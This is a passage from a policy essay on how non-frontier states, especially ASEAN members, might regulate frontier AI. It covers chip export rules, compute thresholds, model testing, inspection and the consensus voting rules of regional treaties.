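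Commitments that require little of states can still be hard to verify. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concludes that if members of an agreement cannot switch off one another's AI infrastructure, they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A violation damages a state's reputation only if others learn who was responsible, and governments often struggle to prove who was behind a cyberattack. Advance notice of a release is a better subject for a protocol because everyone can see whether the notice came.

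Companies might also need their own protocol, since they own the models. Ten of them signed the Paris declaration in November 2026. But a company cannot guarantee something its government may forbid. If Anthropic had promised foreign hospitals uninterrupted access to its models, the American order of June 2026 would have forced it to break that promise within hours.

The easiest mechanism to transfer to AI is letting a treaty take effect state by state, as Latin America's did, so that willing states can start first. A state benefits from reporting serious AI incidents or requiring safety reports from developers even if its neighbours do neither. The mechanism works less well for restrictions that could drive away investment. If Malaysia limited large data centres and Indonesia did not, investors could build in Indonesia instead. A treaty with such a limit should take effect only once the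 members with the most data centres have joined. The haze agreement had no such condition and took effect without Indonesia.

### Territory, chips and the American rule

A nuclear-free zone can exclude missiles because they have a physical location, and so do the computers that train frontier models. A government can refuse a building permit or a grid connection to a data centre for training these models. It has much less control over a finished model that its citizens use from servers abroad.

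The United States has gone further and claimed control over who uses chips from a distance. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop customers getting round chip restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it has worked since 19 November:

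1. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs an American licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that are networked to work as one count together.
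3. The rule applies worldwide, including to American chips inside foreign equipment. It also applies if an owner installs chips for permitted customers and later switches them to Chinese ones.
4. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian company may therefore need US permission to install chips in Malaysia when a qualifying American competitor there does not. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica.

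It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Exporters may not know who a data centre's customers really are, and a Chinese company could rent through a local firm. The United States can set conditions on a data centre in Johor because American companies design the chips. Malaysia can refuse to host the data centre or add its own conditions, but it cannot guarantee the supply of chips. Liu describes a similar limit on control over data, since the American Cloud Act can apply to data stored abroad if an American company owns the servers.

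The rule also formally abolished a US export control on the trained parameters of some models. The Biden administration had issued it in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. General US export rules now focus on chips, which are much harder to copy than parameters.

### A regional ban on large training runs

Suppose the ASEAN states banned any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations on their soil. Inspectors would look for installations of roughly 32,000 H100 chips, the number needed to complete a run of that size in 90 days. This estimate assumes that each chip sustains 40 per cent of its peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which gives about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip over the 90 days. A company could hardly hide that many chips from the utility that supplied their power. At the same rate, 760 chips, the American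 limit for Chinese customers, would need more than ten years to finish the run.

The ban would therefore stop a foreign company from doing a very large training run in the region, but it would miss many strong models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, the ban would stop a company from training a model like Fable in Southeast Asia but would allow most of the Claude models released in 2026. It would not restrict the use of models trained elsewhere.

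The ban would also weaken as better software reduced the computing needed for a given capability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in December 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. Finke notes that even a computing limit below what companies commonly use would not pause AI progress, because training data and methods would continue to improve.

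Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expects this to affect the company more than it affects most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Inspectors would then need to look for about 3,200 H100s running for three months. More organisations own that many chips, so there would be more sites to watch.

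Testing what models can do would address the problem more directly, but it requires much more than a number in a treaty:

- **Thresholds set in advance.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Evaluators then measure how much the model improves their success rate. Governments would have to agree beforehand how large an improvement is unacceptable.
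- **Access before release.** Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. A test at the point of sale would have missed all three.
- **Several measures.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Developers could also game the measure, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn. A model that never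 used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly at predicting ordinary text.

The region could combine the two approaches, using a fairly low computing threshold to determine which companies had to report a training run, and tests to determine whether they could continue developing or release the model. Governments could make compliance a condition of a data centre's permit. Permits would give them no control over a company training in Texas, but they could ask for the same test results before it sold the model locally.

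### Consent before a model enters the market

Closed AI models could fit the consent procedures of the waste and biosafety treaties fairly well. The supplier is known and customers have accounts, so a company can withhold a model from a whole market, as Meta did in the EU. A government could require notice and a safety report before a company offered a new model to its residents. If the government refused consent, some individuals would disguise their location to use the model anyway, but banks and hospitals probably would not.

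A small ministry might struggle to judge the report. Tran compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve without fully understanding how they work. Regulators require clinical trials, approve products in phases and monitor them after sale. A small state could similarly rely on a larger state's tests and concentrate on problems in its own hospitals or schools.

This procedure doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody has to notify a government before its citizens download a file, and the developer may have no local office or customers. These models also limit what a government achieves by refusing a closed one. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by 64 days when its weights became public, Kimi K3 by 95 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. If a government took the 270 days that the biosafety protocol allows to decide on a closed model, its citizens might well be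 able to download an equally strong open one before it decided.

Import consent is therefore unlikely to keep a capability out of a country for long. But it could give the government a few months' warning, which would be useful if a new model was good at finding flaws in software that the country's hospitals and power companies rely on.

### Inspection by neighbours and shared measurement

Argentina and Brazil could inspect each other effectively because they had similar nuclear plants and material that inspectors could weigh. Malaysia and Singapore have large data centres on either side of a narrow strait. Each could send inspectors to count the other's chips, compare the count with purchase records and read the electricity meters.

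The same chips can train a model or serve customers, so counting them does not show how they are used. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such checks, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on computers that nobody monitors. Inspectors from a neighbouring state could do part of this audit, but they would see only the sites in the region.

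The larger obstacle is that non-frontier states have little reason to inspect each other closely. Argentina had good reason to look hard for a Brazilian bomb, but Malaysia has little reason to fear that Singapore is secretly building a frontier model, and neither wants to drive away the foreign companies that rent its data centres. The United States and China have much stronger reasons to inspect each other thoroughly. Among non-frontier states, mutual inspection would be most useful for confirming that a regional training ban was working.

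Shared measurement raises a different problem, because AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own progress, whereas Europe's acid rain network had its own measuring stations. Some developers have begun to publish this evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining loss, but Pachocki acknowledges that such figures are difficult to compare across companies. Sulphur emissions are easier to compare because a tonne is the same in every country.

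Companies also control what outside evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A foreign government reading the assessment still has to take much of it on trust.

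Non-frontier states can measure AI's effects at home without a developer's permission. They can test any model on sale, record fraud and cyberattacks that involve AI, and publish the results in a common format. Tracing the harm to its source would be harder than it was for sulphur, since an attacker can hide which model they used. But these records would let governments bring their own evidence to a negotiation, as Sweden did with acid rain.

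### National laws with foreign reach

A national law can reach a foreign company through something the company needs, such as banks in Singapore or customers in the EU. The American chip rule reaches further than Singapore's haze law or the EU's AI Act because it applies to the chips wherever they are resold.

Most non-frontier states have nothing comparable to withhold, and the Dutch experience with ASML shows that even a unique product may give little independence. Some suppliers might have more influence over China. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon China uses. But they could use this position to influence AI rules only if China could not quickly replace them.

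Small states could increase their influence by passing nearly identical laws. A company might leave one country of ten million people to avoid a reporting duty, but it would be less willing to leave ten such countries. This approach would not require a new regional regulator or the consent of the United States, but every parliament would have to pass much the same text, which did not happen with the African model law on genetically modified organisms. If an open-weight developer has no business in the region, the laws could instead apply to local companies that host its model or build it into their products.

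### How fast holders consented

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and count a length as within a model's reach if the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. For each treaty, the table divides the time a reluctant holder took to accept it by this doubling time. For the waste ban, which holders accepted at different times, the period ends when the amendment took effect.

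| Agreement | Counted from | Counted to | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driftnet moratorium | Tarawa Declaration, Jul 1989 | Japan accepts, Nov 1991 | 28 | 8 |
| Sulphur protocols | Helsinki Protocol, Jul 1985 | Britain accepts a cut, Jun 1994 | 107 | 30 |
| South Pacific nuclear-free zone | Treaty signed, Aug 1985 | France ratifies, Sep 1996 | 133 | 37 |
| Latin American nuclear-free zone | Treaty opens, Feb 1967 | Soviet Union ratifies, Jan 1979 | 143 | 40 |
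| ASEAN haze agreement | Treaty signed, Jun 2002 | Indonesia ratifies, Jan 2015 | 151 | 42 |
| Ban on waste exports | Amendment adopted, Sep 1995 | Takes effect, Dec 2019 | 291 | 81 |
| Biosafety protocol | Text agreed, Jan 2000 | United States still outside, Dec 2026 | 323 so far | 90 |
| Southeast Asian nuclear-free zone | Treaty signed, Dec 1995 | No nuclear power known to have signed, Dec 2026 | 372 so far | 103 |

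Even the driftnet campaign, by far the fastest case, took 28 months. At the current pace, the length of task AI can handle would double about eight times in that period, growing more than 200-fold. METR's longest current estimate is 27 hours, so models would then handle tasks that take a skilled person about three working years. If negotiators started today, models would probably be very different by the time they finished. They should therefore put technical thresholds in an annex that experts can update without every parliament ratifying the treaty again.

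The longer counts are not forecasts. Forty doublings from 27 hours would give a task longer than two billion years, so either the trend or the measure would have to break down long before then. The doubling time also changes, and an early 2025 estimate of about seven months would halve the counts in the table.

A doubling in task length also does not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Performance in everyday work may also be far behind benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's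 data were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times Google's.

The treaty dates are weak evidence of how long diplomacy takes, because they mostly measure how long holders were unwilling to consent. France waited until it had finished testing, and Japan gave way when it faced losing American customers. A serious AI accident or a trade threat could produce consent much faster than the table suggests. But a government can be slow even when it needs nobody else's consent. The EU took 64 months, or about 18 doublings, from proposing its AI Act to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The American chip rule, by contrast, took effect three days after BIS filed it.

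### Withdrawal

How much notice a member must give before leaving a treaty matters more when the technology changes quickly. Finke recommends four months for an agreement that limits frontier training. He imagines a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave and respond before it opened. About 28 per cent of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

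A regional training ban could have a longer notice period, because its members would not need to leave quickly to stay ahead in a race. With four months' notice, a government might be able to announce its withdrawal, approve a data centre the same day and have it running when the ban lapsed. Twelve months would make this harder, especially if members also promised not to begin construction during that time. Finke also proposes reviewing the limits themselves after a fixed time, with a new organisation setting the conditions for relaxing them. This would give a government that thinks the rules are out of date a way to change them without leaving.

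## Where consensus stops enforcement

Where a treaty requires consensus, one government can block any of five decisions: adopting the text, amending it, approving a member's request for an inspection, finding that a member has broken the rules, and penalizing that member. The voting rule often differs among these decisions. The treaty that created Southeast Asia's nuclear-free zone, for example, requires consensus for an amendment but not for an inspection.

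The rule for adopting a text usually comes from the forum where governments negotiate. ASEAN and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) require consensus, while the UN General Assembly allows votes, as did the landmine talks. The table gives the rules at the other four points. "Then two-thirds" means members seek consensus first and can vote if they don't reach it.

| Agreement | Changing or adding rules | Opening an inspection | Finding a breach | Imposing a cost |
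|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American nuclear-free zone | Two-thirds | IAEA decides | Two-thirds | No penalties, but members can report a breach to the UN |
| South Pacific nuclear-free zone | Consensus, then every party must accept | Consensus, then two-thirds | Consensus, then two-thirds | No set penalties; the parties meet at the Forum |
| Southeast Asian nuclear-free zone | Consensus | Consensus, then two-thirds, without accuser or accused | Consensus, then two-thirds | Consensus, then two-thirds |
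| ASEAN haze agreement | Consensus for protocols | No inspections | Consultation only | No penalties |
| Europe's air convention | Consensus | No inspections | Consensus in practice, on a committee's advice | No penalties |
| Basel Convention on waste | Consensus, then three-quarters | No inspections | A committee added in 2002 advises | No penalties, but illegal waste goes back |
| Biosafety protocol | Consensus, then two-thirds | No inspections | A committee advises | No penalties |
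| CCW | Consensus in practice | No inspections | Consultation only | No penalties |
| Landmine treaty | Two-thirds | Consensus, then simple majority | Consensus, then two-thirds | No penalties, but members can request remedies |

None of the nine treaties sets a fixed penalty for a breach, though the *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995) comes close by letting members vote on a response.

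Consensus therefore has much of its effect while a treaty is being drafted. A government that expects to be accused of violations can keep penalties and inspections out of the text, which leaves it little to veto later. Indonesia has never had to block a finding against it under the haze agreement because the agreement gives nobody the power to make one.

Some duties avoid the problem because they need no joint decision. Under the Basel Convention, a country whose exporter ships waste illegally must take the waste back without waiting for a meeting to approve it. Each Pacific state could refuse a driftnet boat a fishing licence on its own. Members of an AI agreement could promise in advance that their banks and chip suppliers would stop serving any project above an agreed limit. Each government would still have to keep its promise, but the project's host could not veto the others' actions.

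### The least willing party

In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, who was studying fisheries talks in the north-east Atlantic, proposed the law of the least ambitious program. If all the significant parties must agree to joint rules, governments will go no further than "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He assumed that each government judges a proposal by its own gains and losses.

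Suppose three countries are negotiating a compulsory test before companies release a new AI model. Country A would accept a delay of up to 90 days, B up to 30 and C up to 7, and each would rather have no rule than a longer delay. If all three have to agree, the treaty can require a delay of at most seven days. Underdal later added that only a party whose participation is essential can hold the treaty to its own limit. If C has no developers and a small market, A and B can agree on 30 days without it. If C is the United States, a treaty without it may change very little.

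At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, supporters kept removing words until Russia and the United States stopped objecting, which fits the law of the least ambitious program well. But *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) describes four situations in which the law fails.

Governments sometimes vote instead of deciding by consensus. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which consensus or unanimity was the formal rule in 47 per cent of cases but the practice in 79 per cent. Qualified majorities were the formal rule in 22 per cent and the practice in 8 per cent. Governments therefore often leave a right to vote unused, as they have in Southeast Asia's nuclear-free zone. The right may still matter, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise first.

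Consensus can also protect an ambitious rule once it exists. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked sanctions against Iraq. Once the sanctions were in place, lifting them also needed the Council's approval, so any permanent member could keep them going. The least ambitious proposal is sometimes to weaken existing arrangements, and consensus can block that too. In 1996 and 1997 several governments, led by Britain, wanted to limit the powers of the European Union's court, but they failed to get the consent they needed from every member.

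The order of decisions can matter too. Suppose A wants a 30-day test, B wants a 7-day test, and both prefer either to nothing. If they consider 30 days first, B can reject it, knowing that A will then accept seven. If they consider seven days first, A can reject it, knowing that B will then accept 30. But the order matters only if rejected proposals can't be brought back, and diplomats negotiating a text by consensus can usually bring them back.

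The reply is most useful for treaties that already exist. A first treaty limiting frontier training would have no earlier rule to protect, so a reluctant technology holder could refuse, much as Underdal predicted. Protecting existing rules also has a drawback for AI, because one satisfied member can keep a policy in place after changing circumstances have made it outdated. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap. If better software made a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations too generous, any member that benefited from the outdated limit could block a lower one.

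Reluctant governments sometimes give way when they are isolated. In the 1980s Britain opposed the European directive on large power stations, which needed unanimity. The other governments compensated Britain's allies in the dispute, and Britain, left alone, conceded. Changing the voting rule helped more when a group of countries objected. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity because more countries were opposed, but they succeeded after the decision moved to majority voting.

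### The same rule for smoke and acid rain

ASEAN's haze agreement and Europe's air convention both require consensus to adopt protocols that add obligations, and both let each protocol set its own conditions for taking effect. Europe adopted eight protocols and ASEAN none, so the consensus requirement cannot explain the whole difference.

Underdal's point about essential parties explains more of it. Sulphur came from many countries, so the first group of countries could make useful cuts without Britain or Poland. A haze protocol without Indonesia would not cover most of the fires.

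Europe's convention also required its members to help pay for a shared monitoring network. Under ASEAN's agreement, each government's own monitoring centre supplies the data on its fires, and contributions to the haze fund are voluntary. According to ASEAN's later roadmap on haze, estimates of the damage varied widely with the method used. Better figures would help Indonesia's neighbours negotiate, but satellites already show roughly where the smoke starts, so a lack of evidence is probably not the main obstacle.

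The effect of a polluting country's own losses on its position depends on whether the people who suffer can put pressure on their government. West Germany changed sides when its forests began to die, at a time when an environmental party was entering parliament. Indonesia has suffered more from its fires than any neighbour has, but the worst smoke falls on Sumatra and Kalimantan, far from the capital, and plantation companies have influence both there and in the capital.

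The European cuts were easier because richer members could afford scrubbers or a switch to gas. The European Union also had a court to enforce its pollution laws, and ASEAN has no such court. Britain had consented to the power-station directive, which required unanimous approval, but it could not veto a later judgment that it had broken the directive.

With majority voting, ten Southeast Asian governments could have found Indonesia in breach during the 2026 haze and published the finding. To do more, they would still have needed either Indonesia's permission to send firefighters or the will to restrict its exports. The agreement already lets any two members call an extra meeting of the parties, but governments that rarely accuse one another in public might be as reluctant to use a vote as to call such a meeting.

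### A banned AI project under the ASEAN Charter

The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* makes consultation and consensus the basic way ASEAN makes decisions. Changing this rule would require consensus and ratification by every member. ASEAN's January 2026 reprint of the charter lists updates only to the annexes.

Suppose ASEAN banned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one member then let a foreign company start one. The company argues that the ban does not cover its project, and the host agrees. If the ban had no enforcement rules of its own, the neighbours would have to use the Charter:

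1. They would ask the host to stop the project. ASEAN's chair or secretary-general could mediate if both sides wanted it.
2. They could propose arbitration. Under a 2010 protocol on disputes, this needs either the host's agreement or a direction from ASEAN's foreign ministers, who decide by consensus.
3. If the dispute remained unresolved, it would go to the summit, where the leaders of all the members meet. Article 20 also sends serious breaches of the Charter there. The host's leader would take part, and nothing in the Charter removes that leader's veto.
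4. If the leaders could not agree, Article 20 would let them choose another way to decide. It does not set out how they make that choice, and under ASEAN's usual practice the host would have to accept it.

The neighbours would have a reasonable legal argument. Article 2 forbids a member to take part in any activity, "including the use of its territory", that threatens another member's sovereignty or stability. But the same article protects members from interference in their internal affairs, and the host could cite that in reply.

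Delay would also favour the host. ASEAN normally holds two summits a year, and a large data centre could finish the training run in about three months. The company might have a trained model before the leaders met, and closing the data centre later would not remove the model.

The Charter provides for neither suspension nor expulsion. Dawn reported in 2007 that a group of elder statesmen had recommended allowing expulsion in exceptional cases, but that the government officials who wrote the draft left it out. ASEAN has since found a partial substitute. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the foreign ministers could not agree to let a political representative of the junta attend that October's summit, so they offered the seat to a non-political official. Myanmar objected, but the other members treated its attendance, rather than its exclusion, as the matter that needed consensus. In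 2023 they also gave Myanmar's 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines. These decisions embarrassed the junta, but the civil war continued.

An AI treaty could avoid most of these problems without changing the Charter, because Article 20 leaves in place the voting rules of other ASEAN agreements. The members could copy the rules of the nuclear-free zone. If all eleven joined, nine governments, excluding the accuser and the host, would vote on a request to inspect the data centre, and six votes would be enough. They could then vote on whether there had been a breach and how to respond. All the members would have to accept these rules when they adopted the treaty, but they might do so more readily before any of them had a project to protect.

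The "ASEAN Minus X" formula would be less useful. It lets members that are ready carry out a commitment while the others, the X, wait. Under the Charter, it applies only to economic commitments and only if all members agree to use it. It could help with shared rules for AI services, since Singapore could start before Laos had the staff. A ban on autonomous weapons is not an economic commitment, and a limit on data centres might not count as one. Even if it did, the formula would only excuse the slower members, so the training run would be allowed if its host were one of them.

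ASEAN's trade procedure handles vetoes better. In the dispute system that the Charter assigns to economic agreements, a panel's ruling takes effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it, a rule often called reverse consensus. The winning side can therefore preserve the ruling by refusing to reject it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the same method, but it still appoints its appeal judges by ordinary consensus. This allowed the United States to block new appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. After that, a government that lost a case could stall the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges.

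For now, ASEAN has only voluntary guidance on AI itself. Putra points out in *Governing AI in Southeast Asia* that ASEAN cannot punish a member for taking a different course. He still suggests the haze agreement as a precedent for common ground on AI. That agreement shows that members can agree on a difficult subject but may leave out the means to enforce what they agreed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends a regional review of how members apply the AI principles. This would probably be easier than enforcement because it would need members' cooperation but no power to punish them.

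### Ways round a veto

The best-known attempt to remove a single government's veto comes from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. In January 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the CSCE's foreign ministers adopted "consensus minus one", a rule that let them act without a state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments.

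The rule in paragraph 16 of CSCE (1992) allows only political declarations and other political steps that apply outside the offender's territory. Members could use such a rule to suspend a government that hosted a banned AI project, but not to send inspectors into its data centre.

They have used it once. In July 1992 they suspended Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, and planned to review the decision by 13 October. According to OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000. The other members also lost their monitoring in Kosovo and two other regions in 1993, when Belgrade refused to let the organisation's monitors stay while it was excluded.

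A single ally can also shield a government from the rule, because all the other states have to agree. Belarus would almost certainly protect Russia. Vogel (2024), in *Troubled Waters*, thinks other states would probably veto an attempt to exclude either country by abolishing consensus. The OSCE also has a "consensus minus two" rule, which lets ministers send two states in a dispute to conciliation even if both object, but they have never used it.

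Opt-in protocols and treaties among willing states also avoid a veto, but they leave out the states least willing to change. Eastern members of Europe's air convention did not accept many of its limits, and the largest military powers never joined the landmine treaty. Such agreements work best when the members can achieve something useful by themselves. They can do so by sharing reports of AI accidents, but a single developer outside a ban on superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose.

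### What consensus protects

The OSCE's consensus rule dates from 1973. According to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Challenges in the OSCE* (2017), governments chose it so that their commitments would bind all of them equally. Security and Human Rights Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) defends the rule on similar grounds, arguing that a state that has approved every commitment cannot easily claim that others forced one on it. Consent gives critics of a violation a stronger argument, but it does not ensure compliance, since Russia had accepted the principles it broke in Ukraine.

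Consensus also keeps powerful states participating. In 2014 Russia kept OSCE inspectors out of Crimea but approved a wider monitoring mission in Ukraine (Euronews, 2014). Russia later used its veto to end the OSCE's field operations in Ukraine, according to the International Crisis Group. The group still advises Western governments not to push for Russia's suspension, because it thinks Russia would probably withdraw and the OSCE would then lose a possible role in monitoring a ceasefire.

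Requiring consensus leads to delays and concessions. Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, describes how OSCE members failed to agree on a budget from 2021 until March 2026, leaving the organisation to run on monthly emergency funding. She still prefers more flexible procedures to suspending anyone. The members agreed on the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026 (OSCE, 2026). Russia's envoy said that his government had joined the consensus because the drafters had taken account of its remarks, according to Мамров (2026), in *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*. Spending on the organisation's human rights bodies, which Moscow criticises, will not rise. A week later the members were again seeking unanimity, this time on who would chair the organisation, according to Euronews' *OSCE summit seeks its new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026).

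Frontier AI presents the same choice. A majority could adopt a limit on training over American objections, but the United States could stay out or leave. A weaker agreement that included both the United States and China might give other governments information about what those two countries were building. That would justify some concessions on the text, but it is a poor reason to let a member veto an inspection of its own data centre, since the member has already consented to the rule being checked.

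Small states have their own reason to value consensus. Under majority voting, eight ASEAN members with few data centres could impose a strict limit over the objections of Singapore and Malaysia, which would bear most of the burden. Weighting votes by population would protect Singapore even less, since Indonesia has about two-fifths of the region's people.

But a veto for every member also lets an outside power block a decision by winning over just one of them. In July 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in the organisation's 45 years. Cambodia, which chaired the meeting and relied heavily on Chinese aid, had refused to include the Philippines' and Viet Nam's maritime disputes with China. Washington or Beijing could try to block a regional AI rule in the same way, by offering one government chips or investment to object.
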